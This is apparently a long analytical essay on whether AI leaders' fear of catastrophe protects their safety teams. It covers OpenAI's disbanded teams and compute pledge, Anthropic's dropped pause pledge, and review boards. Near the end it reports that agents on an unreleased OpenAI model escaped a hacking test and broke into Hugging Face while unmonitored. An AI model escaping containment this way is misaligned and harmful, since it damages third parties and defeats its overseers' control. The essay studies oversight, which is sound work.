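Here *b* is the probability the leader assigns to the risk being real, and *L* is how bad a catastrophe would be. If the risk is real, heeding the team lowers the chance of catastrophe by *r*. But the resulting delay has a chance *s* of letting a rival take the lead, which would raise the chance of catastrophe by *d*. *C* is the commercial cost of heeding the team, in the same units as *L*.

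Let L be 1000 and C be 5, so that a catastrophe is 200 times as bad as the commercial cost. Let r be 0.02, s be 0.2 and d be 0.05. Then s × d is 0.01, which is half of r, so the race cancels half of the benefit. The left-hand side is 10 × b, and the leader heeds the team only if b is above 0.5. Changing one number at a time gives the following results.

| Change from the first case | r − s × d | Credence needed to heed the team |
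|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | above 0.5 |
| Commercial cost rises to 8 | 0.01 | above 0.8 |
| Rivals agree to slow down too (s = 0) | 0.02 | above 0.25 |
| Catastrophe counts 100 times as much (L = 100,000) | 0.01 | above 0.005 |
| Delay is twice as likely to hand over the lead (s = 0.4) | 0 | no credence is enough |
| The rival is more dangerous (d = 0.15) | −0.01 | no credence is enough |

When d is 0.15, the leader believes that heeding the team makes a catastrophe more likely overall. A stronger belief in catastrophic risk then hurts the team's standing. A leader with a credence of 0.1 sees a small added danger from slowing down, and a leader who is certain sees ten times as much.

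The case with the larger L is probably closer to how a sincere believer thinks, because human extinction is surely more than 200 times as bad as a late product. The commercial cost hardly matters to such a person, and a credence of 1% is enough. But this holds only if r is greater than s × d. So as leaders take extinction more seriously, their treatment of the safety team depends less on money and more on what they think of their rivals.

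This is more worrying because nobody can measure s and d, and the person estimating them runs a company that profits from staying ahead. Coxon told Mills that it sometimes felt as if there was "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead. In the first case above, a leader whose paranoia doubles their estimate of s has no reason left to listen to the safety team. But Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was predicting that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners.

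The argument also has a logical problem, because the value of d depends on the company being more careful than its rival. Each time the company overrules its safety team to stay ahead, it becomes a little more like the rival, and the world has less to lose if the rival wins. A leader can use the race argument once without much difficulty, but one who uses it at every release ends up running a company that thinks it is careful but mostly isn't. Amodei could reply that a leading company still raises standards elsewhere, for instance by supporting safety laws that a smaller company couldn't influence. That reply has some force, but he presents it as a lesson from experience, and it would be hard to test.

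Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, calls the situation a trap in which everyone involved seems to believe in the risk and nobody thinks they can stop alone. An agreement between the companies would be a way out because it would lower s. Coxon thought that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face had made such agreements more feasible between American companies, though he didn't think the world was on track to prevent a global race. Amodei has called for the industry to slow down, but Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own and do the rest only if its competitors do too. Both a sincere believer in the race argument and someone looking for an excuse would take that position, and they would act differently only after the competitors agreed.

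The race argument also affects some parts of a safety team's standing more than others. Funding the team rarely lets a rival take the lead, especially at a company as rich as Anthropic or OpenAI, but letting the team hold back a model might. A leader who accepts the argument can therefore fund safety staff generously and overrule them on important decisions without feeling inconsistent.

### Does the leader have the power?

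Anthropic's founders have an unusual amount of control over the company. They have arranged its shares so that public shareholders will have no say in how it is run, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Mowshowitz writes that the seven founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and that together with employees they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body Anthropic set up to guard its mission. Ordinary investors therefore can't vote to stop the founders from giving up revenue for safety, or from dropping a safety measure. Founder control makes a leader's wishes more decisive, so how well it protects safety staff depends on the founders' judgement.

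Even founders with that much control answer to governments. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, citing Politico, reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its tools in some offensive operations. In its prospectus, the company warned that its public positions could bring investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts. The Pentagon case shows that Anthropic's leaders could refuse a powerful customer but did not control the penalty for doing so.

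The contracts leaders sign can also limit this protection, though more slowly. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The company has warned that slower growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default, because much of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. In the formula, each new contract raises C for every later decision. A leader who would gladly have accepted a six-month delay when the company was small might find a few years later that the same delay threatens its survival, even if they fear AI as much as before. Frontier research, including safety research on the best models, does need the computing power, as leaders argue in their defence, but committing to buy it also makes it more expensive for the company to do what its safety staff ask.

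### How belief can make a team weaker

Even if all four premises hold, and the leader is sincere, curious, willing to make sacrifices for safety, and in control, the safety team still might not be secure. The leader wants the danger to be found and dealt with, and that doesn't have to involve this particular team. In at least three ways, believing in the danger can even make the team's position worse than it would be under an executive who had never thought about it.

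One reason a leader's belief might not protect safety staff is that believers trust their own judgement of risk. A typical executive at Twitter had no theory of photo cropping and had to rely on Rumman Chowdhury's team to explain what was wrong with it. A chief executive who has worried about superintelligence for ten years has their own theories, and may regard the safety staff as colleagues with a different opinion. Such a leader can see a mistake where an outsider would see expert advice. Anthropic changed its safety framework to remove its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control, and Amodei defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. This kind of flexibility moves decisions from a written rule to the judgement of the people in charge. That may well produce better decisions if their judgement is good, but it leaves a safety team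 with fewer written commitments to cite when it disagrees with them.

Belief also gives leaders a moral reason for secrecy. Leaders who think their technology could kill people will see a leak as dangerous as well as expensive, because a careless rival or a hostile state might use what it learns. Anthropic's prospectus lists company insiders, and impostors who get themselves hired, among the threats to its confidential data. Precautions against leaks are sensible, but they also make it harder for safety staff to take their evidence to regulators, other researchers or the public, and in a dispute the company can use confidentiality as grounds for firing them. Coxon rejected the word "whistleblower" because, as he saw it, he hadn't revealed any company secrets and was only saying in public what researchers say in private. He avoided that kind of trouble by keeping to general warnings, but those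 are also the easiest to dismiss. An employee who had found a specific fault in a model would have a stronger case, but confidentiality would make it much harder to present.

Finally, a leader who cares about safety is likely to say that it is everyone's job. This seems to raise safety's status, and it can justify integration, but it may leave no one in particular responsible. Smith and colleagues saw something like this among product managers, where shared accountability without clear definitions often led to inaction. One manager, Peter, described the number of teams a product had to pass through and said he supposed he was "just trusting my colleagues" to have approved it already.

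However, many of the product managers who did nothing assumed that a specialised team was dealing with the problem, so keeping a separate team can also encourage everyone else to stop paying attention. Smith and colleagues favour collective responsibility, provided people have clear roles and the company rewards them for the work. A leader who declares safety to be everyone's job without meeting those conditions takes away the safety team's claim to special authority and gives its duties to people whose promotions depend on shipping products.

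## Whether safety teams keep their existence, resources and independence

Between 2024 and 2026 OpenAI broke up three teams that worked on the dangers or social effects of advanced AI. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI also broke up a fourth, Preparedness, which the company denies. OpenAI moved the staff to other groups or invited them to look for another job inside the company, rather than laying them off en masse as Twitter and Microsoft did when they ended their ethics teams. The work may have continued in other groups, which makes OpenAI's record harder to judge.

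| Team | Dates | Task | Reported size | Heads | Where the staff went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Controlling AI more capable than people | About 25 at the end | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Other groups at OpenAI |
| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Preparing OpenAI and the world for human-level AI | Unknown | Miles Brundage | Other teams, though about half left |
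| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to early 2026 | Promoting OpenAI's mission | 7 | Joshua Achiam | Other teams |
| Preparedness | Late 2023 to July 2026, or still running | Measuring catastrophic risk from new models | Unknown | Aleksander Mądry, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, Dylan Scandinaro | Groups divided by subject |

### Superalignment and the 20% pledge

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, a few weeks after Altman signed the extinction statement. Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led it with Leike, a longtime researcher there. Their job was to find ways of controlling superintelligence. OpenAI warned in the announcement that such a system could threaten humanity's existence, and admitted that it didn't know how to steer one. It pledged to the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." (Compute is the computing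 power needed to train and run models.)

The pledge was a much stronger signal of belief than a signature. In CSET's terms, OpenAI had tied its hands, since anyone who learned what the team received could compare it with the pledge. But the wording made that comparison difficult. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said that OpenAI never set clear rules for calculating the share. The pledge could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years with most of the commitment in the fourth. It also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it became a smaller share of the company's total as OpenAI bought more chips.

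Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to 20%. Its compute came from the ordinary company budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could request more for new projects between budgets, but executives routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. According to Tech Brew, a 2026 New Yorker investigation of Altman reported that the team got only around 1% or 2%, on the oldest hardware.

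The size of the shortfall depends on how one reads the pledge. At 5% a year, the team was due a little over 4% by the time it closed after about ten months, so 1% or 2% is less than half of what even this modest reading required. The gap could be smaller if the New Yorker's figure is a share of OpenAI's compute at the time rather than its compute in July 2023. If the company's total had doubled since then, 2% of the new total would equal 4% of the old one. And if OpenAI had meant to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, it had not yet broken its pledge when it closed the team in May 2024.

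OpenAI could also argue that it had pledged the compute to an effort rather than a particular team, so safety research elsewhere in the company should count toward the pledge. That would be a fair point if OpenAI showed how much compute the other work received. Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or shares, but their accounts agree with one another and with Leike's public statements. It is fairly safe to conclude that the team got much less than outsiders had been led to expect, though the exact percentage is uncertain.

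In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising a superintelligence. One of Kahn's sources said the team couldn't pursue its more ambitious ideas without more compute.

The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other directors to fire Altman, who was back within days. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share of compute. On this account, the team depended on one well-placed sponsor even with a public pledge behind it, much like the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If so, the case is stronger evidence against the idea that belief protects safety teams, because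 even a co-founder who feared superintelligence and sat on the board couldn't get the team what the company had promised.

Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike announced his resignation two days later. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute, which made it harder and harder to do crucial research. His broader reason was that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

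Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They wanted more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was developing and less on theories about making later, more powerful ones safe. This view is defensible, since theories about systems that don't exist are easy to get wrong. But OpenAI had created Superalignment because it had no method for controlling those later systems, and it still had none when it closed the team.

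Altman's doubts about such work may go deeper. Tech Brew reports that he told the magazine his "vibes" were a poor match for much of traditional AI safety. He promised only in general terms that the company would continue safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects." Yet he has warned about superintelligence since 2015. The simplest way to reconcile these remarks is that he fears the technology but doesn't think much of safety specialists, or at least of their methods, in which case his fear would give a safety team very little protection.

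### AGI Readiness

Miles Brundage advised OpenAI on whether it and the rest of the world were ready for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), the company's term for AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. When he resigned in October 2024, after more than six years, OpenAI dispersed the team that had worked with him on this question. Its economists went to the company's new chief economist, some projects went to the Mission Alignment team, and the remaining staff went elsewhere in the company.

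Brundage left OpenAI on good terms. He said that its restrictions on what he could publish had become too much for him, and that he had already told executives and the board a fair amount of what he thought they needed to do. He concluded that neither OpenAI, any other leading laboratory, nor the world was ready for AGI, and he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

If he was right about that, the leaders broke up the team even though they accepted its most important finding, so their reason can't have been that they thought its warnings were silly. A shortage of chips can't explain much either, since people who study policy need very few. The most charitable explanation is that the leaders expected other teams to carry on the work, though that would depend on whether the staff moved to those teams too.

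Rosie Campbell, who had worked on the team, testified about this in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's suit against OpenAI. She said the team had studied the risks of AGI and was particularly concerned about a few companies gaining too much power (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). OpenAI gave the team's members the chance to find other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left. About half of the team also left without taking another post, according to her testimony in Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. She told the court that OpenAI's mission would be difficult to achieve without that kind of work.

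Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness, so her testimony calls for some caution. But she was under oath, and some of it didn't help Musk, such as her statement that his own company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. She also doesn't seem to have always wanted Altman to fail. In 2023 she signed the letter asking for his return, because she feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she trusted less.

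The team's size is unknown, so half of it could be a handful of people, and some of them may have had better offers. Even so, a transfer preserves a team's expertise only if people accept it. Most of the staff would probably have taken the new posts if the work had been much the same under a different manager.

On cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers asked Campbell whether developing AI required massive amounts of compute, such as OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. She agreed that commercial products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission." Her team, Readiness, mostly needed people who were free to study uncomfortable questions. Leike would probably have disagreed with her, since his experiments at Superalignment needed a great deal of compute, on the same chips that the company used for its products.

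### Mission Alignment

Altman announced the Mission Alignment team on 25 September 2024, the same day Murati said she was leaving. Joshua Achiam led the team, which was meant to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that in early 2026 OpenAI transferred the team's seven employees to other teams and gave Achiam the title of chief futurist. By August he had reportedly left the company.

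It is debatable whether Mission Alignment was a safety team. Promoting a mission is a vaguer job than testing models or finding ways to control them, and seven people could hardly have done much of either. Its closure is therefore weaker evidence of lost safety work than the other cases. But Brundage had helped to move some of the Readiness team's projects to Mission Alignment, and those projects lost their second team within about a year and a half. Anyone who stayed with them through both closures would have faced the kind of disruption that ethics staff described to Ali and colleagues, though at a slower pace.

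### Preparedness and the merger with research

OpenAI set up the Preparedness team in late 2023 to measure whether its newest models could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. After Leike left, Altman and Brockman said they wanted more of this kind of safety work. If OpenAI's leaders had simply preferred practical testing to theory, Preparedness should have been the most secure of the four teams.

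OpenAI had trouble keeping a head of its Preparedness team. In July 2024 it moved Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT, from that post to research on AI reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, but in the spring of 2025 he gave up management to write code on a healthcare team as what he called an "intern." A spokesperson said then that several teams shared the preparedness work and that a committee of employees called the Safety Advisory Group governed it. OpenAI seems to have had no head of Preparedness from Candela's departure until February 2026, when it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic.

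A larger reorganisation came that July, as Johannes Heidecke was leaving OpenAI. He had joined in 2021 and run its safety systems since 2024. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, relays a Wired report that chief research officer Mark Chen announced in a staff memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Stan notes that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

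In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over separate parts of the team's work, such as biology and cybersecurity. Scandinaro stayed at the company to work on the implications of recursive self-improvement. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* says OpenAI was streamlining before selling shares to the public, after Altman asked employees to cut back on "side quests" and focus on ChatGPT. Engadget refers to "staff cuts," but TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) found no sign that anyone had lost a job.

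OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain as head of safety. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carries the same statement. TNW added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its story.

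The two accounts differ less than the word "disbanded" suggests, because in both, different people lead the work on different dangers. OpenAI did not name a replacement for Scandinaro as head of Preparedness, and sixteen months earlier it had described the work as spread across several teams. Whether such a group still counts as one team depends partly on how "team" is defined.

The more important disagreement is about who manages these leaders. TNW's original article says that decisions about dangerous models now sit with senior people in the teams shipping the product. If so, someone who finds a serious biological risk might have to report it to a manager who wants the release to go ahead. In OpenAI's version, that person reports to Jain, whose job is safety. This would leave the safety work much more independent, and an organisation chart would show which version is right. But even in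 OpenAI's version, Jain's teams report to Glaese, who is also responsible for research.

Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics and reportedly its only dedicated ethicist, also left that summer, less than a year after joining. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* sensibly warns against assuming that she, Heidecke and Achiam shared a grievance, since nothing public connects their reasons. Heidecke's exit still matters because, after two years in the post, he presumably knew which executives would listen and what earlier disputes had settled. An interim head has to learn this while other people are reorganising the teams she manages.

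### Is integration an improvement?

Moving safety staff closer to the people who build models could well make them more effective. Suppose a biologist on a separate team first tests a model shortly before its release and finds that it gives useful advice on growing a dangerous virus. By then the company has spent heavily on training, and she can ask for little more than a filter on the answers. If she had worked with the people choosing the training data, she might have persuaded them to leave out the most dangerous material before training began. Tom's Guide says that, in general, developers have already made many of the decisions that shape a model when a separate team arrives at the end. TNW adds that a central team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them.

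Holmes wrote *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* in 2024, two weeks after the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team resigned. OpenAI said it had moved the team's researchers into its wider research division instead of keeping them as a separate team. Holmes was open to this, but he thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

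A separate team also isn't necessarily independent. Superalignment had its own name and two senior leaders, but it still had to ask the vice president of research for chips, and he refused. So merging it into research changed its formal position less than one might think.

Integrating safety with research does threaten a safety team's ability to take a disagreement to the chief executive. Suppose a safety researcher wants three more weeks of tests and a research manager wants to start the next stage of training on Monday. If safety and research have separate heads who both report to the chief executive, they can take the dispute to him, and he has to choose. If one vice president runs both, she can settle it herself. He may never hear about it, and then his fear of catastrophe can't influence the decision. The researcher would be better off if the vice president cared about safety even more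 than he does, and she might. But the safety staff would then depend on her staying in the job and keeping her views, much as Superalignment depended on Sutskever.

Staff who lose such an argument have few other places to raise it. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers over their contacts with an outside specialist (Hindustan Times, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*).

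Integrating specialists with engineers might work better with compulsory checks, like the privacy and security reviews that some ethics staff envied. Running such checks gives specialists early influence and spares them a new argument before each launch, which sitting next to engineers wouldn't do by itself.

If OpenAI's integration is an improvement, the company should be able to name models that it trained differently because safety staff were involved from the start. The transferred staff should still spend most of their time on safety a year later. Someone who isn't responsible for the launch should hear their objections, with a written record of the answer. Research on future systems should continue even when it doesn't help the next product, because that is the easiest work for a busy research manager to drop. If OpenAI pledges a share of its compute again, it should say how it will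 calculate that share. If integration instead dilutes safety work, former safety staff would move into ordinary research or leave, and nobody could say who was responsible for a danger that spanned two subjects, such as a model that used its hacking skills to get hold of biological data.

Judged this way, the evidence on AGI Readiness points to dilution, because about half of its people left. Superalignment's compute fell far short of the pledge while the team was still separate, so integration didn't cause the shortfall, but there is little sign that integration fixed it. Preparedness is too recent to judge. OpenAI did slow work on its next model in August, after the reported break-up, so it evidently still had some way of noticing danger.

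OpenAI has merged other teams too. In November 2026 it dismantled its standalone robotics team and moved the staff into research and product groups, according to Ryan, in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*. The company said its general models could now handle robotics tasks without a separate organisation. It had also closed its video app, Sora. These changes make it less likely that OpenAI's leaders singled out safety staff because they found them annoying. It looks more like the company was simplifying itself before selling shares.

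If that explanation is right, the leaders weren't hostile to safety teams, but it doesn't support the argument that their belief protects those teams. Someone who thought AI might end the world would presumably treat the people measuring the danger differently from the people building robots. A robotics team can join a larger research group without losing much, since both want the robot to work. A safety team sometimes has to argue against releasing a successful product, so it loses more by joining the group that made the product.

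### Anthropic's teams

Several of OpenAI's safety researchers moved to Anthropic. Leike joined within weeks of resigning and led similar research there, reporting at first to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had worked on alignment, followed in August 2024 but left within about six months. Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI in 2026.

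Anthropic divides its safety work among several groups, including Hubinger's team and the one that studies the inner workings of models. Leike originally reported to the company's head of science, an arrangement similar to the one OpenAI adopted in July 2026. Anthropic's safety staff therefore don't seem to owe their position to an unusually independent reporting structure. If they are better protected, it is more likely because the founders wanted this research from the beginning and still run the company.

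The second of those groups is the best evidence of the founders' commitment, because by Amodei's account Anthropic funded it for about four years while it had no commercial value. That is much longer than Superalignment or Mission Alignment existed. No break-up of an Anthropic safety team comparable to the ones at OpenAI has come to light. However, outsiders know much less about the size of Anthropic's safety teams, their growth relative to the company, or their share of its compute, which are the figures that revealed Superalignment's weakness. OpenAI's staff have also discussed such matters with reporters and under oath, while Anthropic's staff have not faced similar questioning in a trial.

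In August 2026 Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. That is six times the number of people left on OpenAI's Superalignment team when it closed, and it was probably a sacrifice for the company, since those engineers could have been building features for customers. But it isn't the same as adding 150 people to a safety team. Better security can reduce catastrophic risk, for instance by making it harder for someone to steal a model or for an agent to break out of a test. Customers pay for reliability anyway, and privacy has traditionally been the concern of ethics teams. The move's effect on catastrophic risk depends on how many of the engineers went into security and how long they stay there.

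Anthropic has gone further in letting outsiders in. In the autumn of 2026, it agreed to give staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, what it called "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems, though Hindustan Times notes that this access excluded the design of its models. METR's staff don't depend on Anthropic's managers for promotion, so they are independent in a way that an employee reporting to the head of research can't be, but they still depend on Anthropic for access.

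## Whether safety findings can delay or stop a model

A safety team can have all the staff and chips it wants and still be unable to hold back a model it thinks is dangerous, because its power depends on how the company has to treat its findings. If the team only *advises*, a manager can ignore it. If its review is a *required step*, the manager has to wait for it but can then release the model regardless of the findings. The requirement is still useful, because the person who decides has to see the findings first and can't later claim ignorance. A team with a *veto* can keep a model back until it is satisfied.

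### What the published rules allow

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. A model counts as High if it significantly adds to an existing route to severe harm, and as Critical if it opens a new one. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI commits not to release a High model without adequate safeguards. A Critical model needs adequate safeguards during development too, and OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has specified what those safeguards would be.

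OpenAI staff test each new frontier model before release and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group. The group judges how dangerous the model is and whether the safeguards are good enough. It then sends a recommendation to the chief executive, or someone he designates, who makes the final decision. The company's leadership also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve for a year at a time.

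The leadership can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster" under the framework. That rule is reasonable because a committee that could block a release by never finishing its review would have an unintended veto. But it also lets an impatient chief executive skip the group. The tests are required, but the group's recommendation is advisory and the safety staff have no veto. The board can reverse the chief executive's decision.

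The framework does give safety staff some help. The group has the final say when it is unclear whether the rules cover a model. Any employee can also ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, except for very sensitive information. Colleagues can therefore find out if the chief executive overrules the group.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, gives more power to one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Every three to six months, the company's experts write a Risk Report on its models. After colleagues criticise the draft, the report goes to the chief executive and the officer, who together decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will train or release as a result. The officer's duties include approving relevant decisions about training and release.

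On paper, Anthropic's officer appears to have a veto, a power that no employee below the chief executive has under OpenAI's framework. But Anthropic's governance rules don't cover a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive, and the officer doesn't have to come from a safety team. The other safety staff advise by writing the assessment and commenting on it.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve it only if the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument that its models add little to the danger from everyone else's. Like the race argument, this is convenient for a company that wants to move quickly, so it makes sense for someone other than the chief executive to check it. OpenAI has a similar clause, which lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably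 dangerous model without them. OpenAI would have to disclose this publicly and remain more careful than the competitor, but the clause doesn't require the board's approval.

### The Deployment Safety Board

In 2022, OpenAI already required new models to pass a review before release by the Deployment Safety Board, which it ran jointly with Microsoft. *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, describes how the companies bypassed the board. In late 2022, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 on users in India without the board's approval.

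In May 2026, at the trial of Musk's suit against OpenAI, Mira Murati testified by video that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no," according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026), which relies on The Verge's report from the trial.

These were separate events, though press accounts sometimes confuse them. Microsoft went ahead with the India test without approval. Murati's evidence was about a false claim that a model didn't need approval. Hagey identifies that model as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023, about a year after the India test.

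Murati now runs a competing AI company, which may affect her view of Altman. But she was under oath, and Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she also testified to wanting him to remain chief executive in 2023. Her testimony was about what Altman told her, so it doesn't establish whether the model was released without review.

Both episodes, which directors later held against Altman, show two weaknesses in a required step. A partner with access to the model may skip it, and someone has to decide which models the rule covers. In Murati's account, the answer came from the chief executive, who had the most to gain from a quick release. The 2025 framework gives that decision to the Safety Advisory Group, which is an improvement as long as the chief executive lets the group make it.

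### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic had a stricter rule for more than two years, starting in September 2023. Its policy paired levels of capability with safeguards, and the company said it would pause if a model was going to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. This gave safety staff some leverage, since a launch could depend on their work. In the post explaining the later change, Anthropic (2026) says the rule led it to build better filters against dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons, which were part of the safeguards it activated in May 2025.

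In the same month, though, Anthropic narrowed the matching security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic (2026) called this a minor revision in its running list of policy updates. Perhaps it was, but the company could change the standard at the moment it had to meet it.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge altogether. Its main reason was the race argument, and it added that a developer that stopped alone would lose its ability to do safety research. It also thought that Washington had turned against regulation, and that some of the later safeguards, such as security strong enough to keep out the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for a single company.

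Another reason was that the thresholds had turned out to be vague. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. The company supported a laboratory trial to get better evidence. The results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models come out before such long trials finish.

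This vagueness matters for safety staff because a finding can trigger a pause only if someone is willing to declare that the model has crossed the line. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare this, because doing so could be very expensive. Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic had determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. An evaluator who disagreed with the determination would have had to argue for a costly conclusion from ambiguous evidence.

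The old pledge always had exceptions. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second also let it do so if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause anyway. They first reacted rather negatively to the revision, but came to think that an honest policy was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep.

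They still thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public pledge would have brought heavy scrutiny, and they doubted that an alarming Risk Report would bring as much. A researcher who objects to a release can therefore no longer use the strong argument that executives promised to stop. She can still tell them that the company will have to describe the danger in a report.

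Anthropic has kept part of the pledge. If it develops a model that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, it will delay further work until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and only while it believes it has a significant lead. In April 2026 it also clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, which lets its leaders choose a pause but gives no one else the right to require one.

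### The Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's pauses

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face's systems. No safety finding had stopped the model beforehand. OpenAI admitted that it had not been monitoring the model, according to TNW's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. In October, OpenAI dismissed some of the staff who had investigated the incident.

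Nathan Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model looked "awfully like" it had met OpenAI's definition of Critical, and Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed. If they were right, OpenAI should have halted development until it had specified adequate safeguards. But the framework lets OpenAI decide whether a model meets the definition by weighing all the evidence rather than applying a fixed test score, so outsiders could only ask whether OpenAI disputed the rating.

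OpenAI next acted on a different model, GPT-6 Astra, which had played no part in the attack. In early August it said that internal tests had found Astra so good at hacking that the company could not rule out a Critical rating. It paused the Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 18 August OpenAI also announced that it had paused two weeks of *reinforcement learning* intended to prepare models for release. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score.) It was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, along with a significant number of research jobs involving Astra or hacking, and was rewriting the Preparedness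 Framework. In the 2025 version, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still working on the update when it had a model that might already have reached that level.

These pauses held up people who wanted to get on with their work. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, said the company had to bring its training runs up to the new requirements and that people would be "unable to proceed" until it did.

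It is less clear whether safety staff imposed the delay on the leadership. TNW pointed out in August that OpenAI hadn't said who made the decision. The findings came from the company's own evaluations, but its public statements didn't credit them to a particular team. Glaese was responsible for both the delayed research and the safety work that held it up. Either she put safety first even though this delayed her own research groups, or she was carrying out a decision made by her superiors.

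The Critical rating changed the terms of Astra's release but did not stop it, and any delay came from the August pauses. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed the rating, making Astra its first model at that level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserved the full abilities for a small group of testers. This is consistent with the framework, which allows the release of a very dangerous model if the safeguards are good enough.

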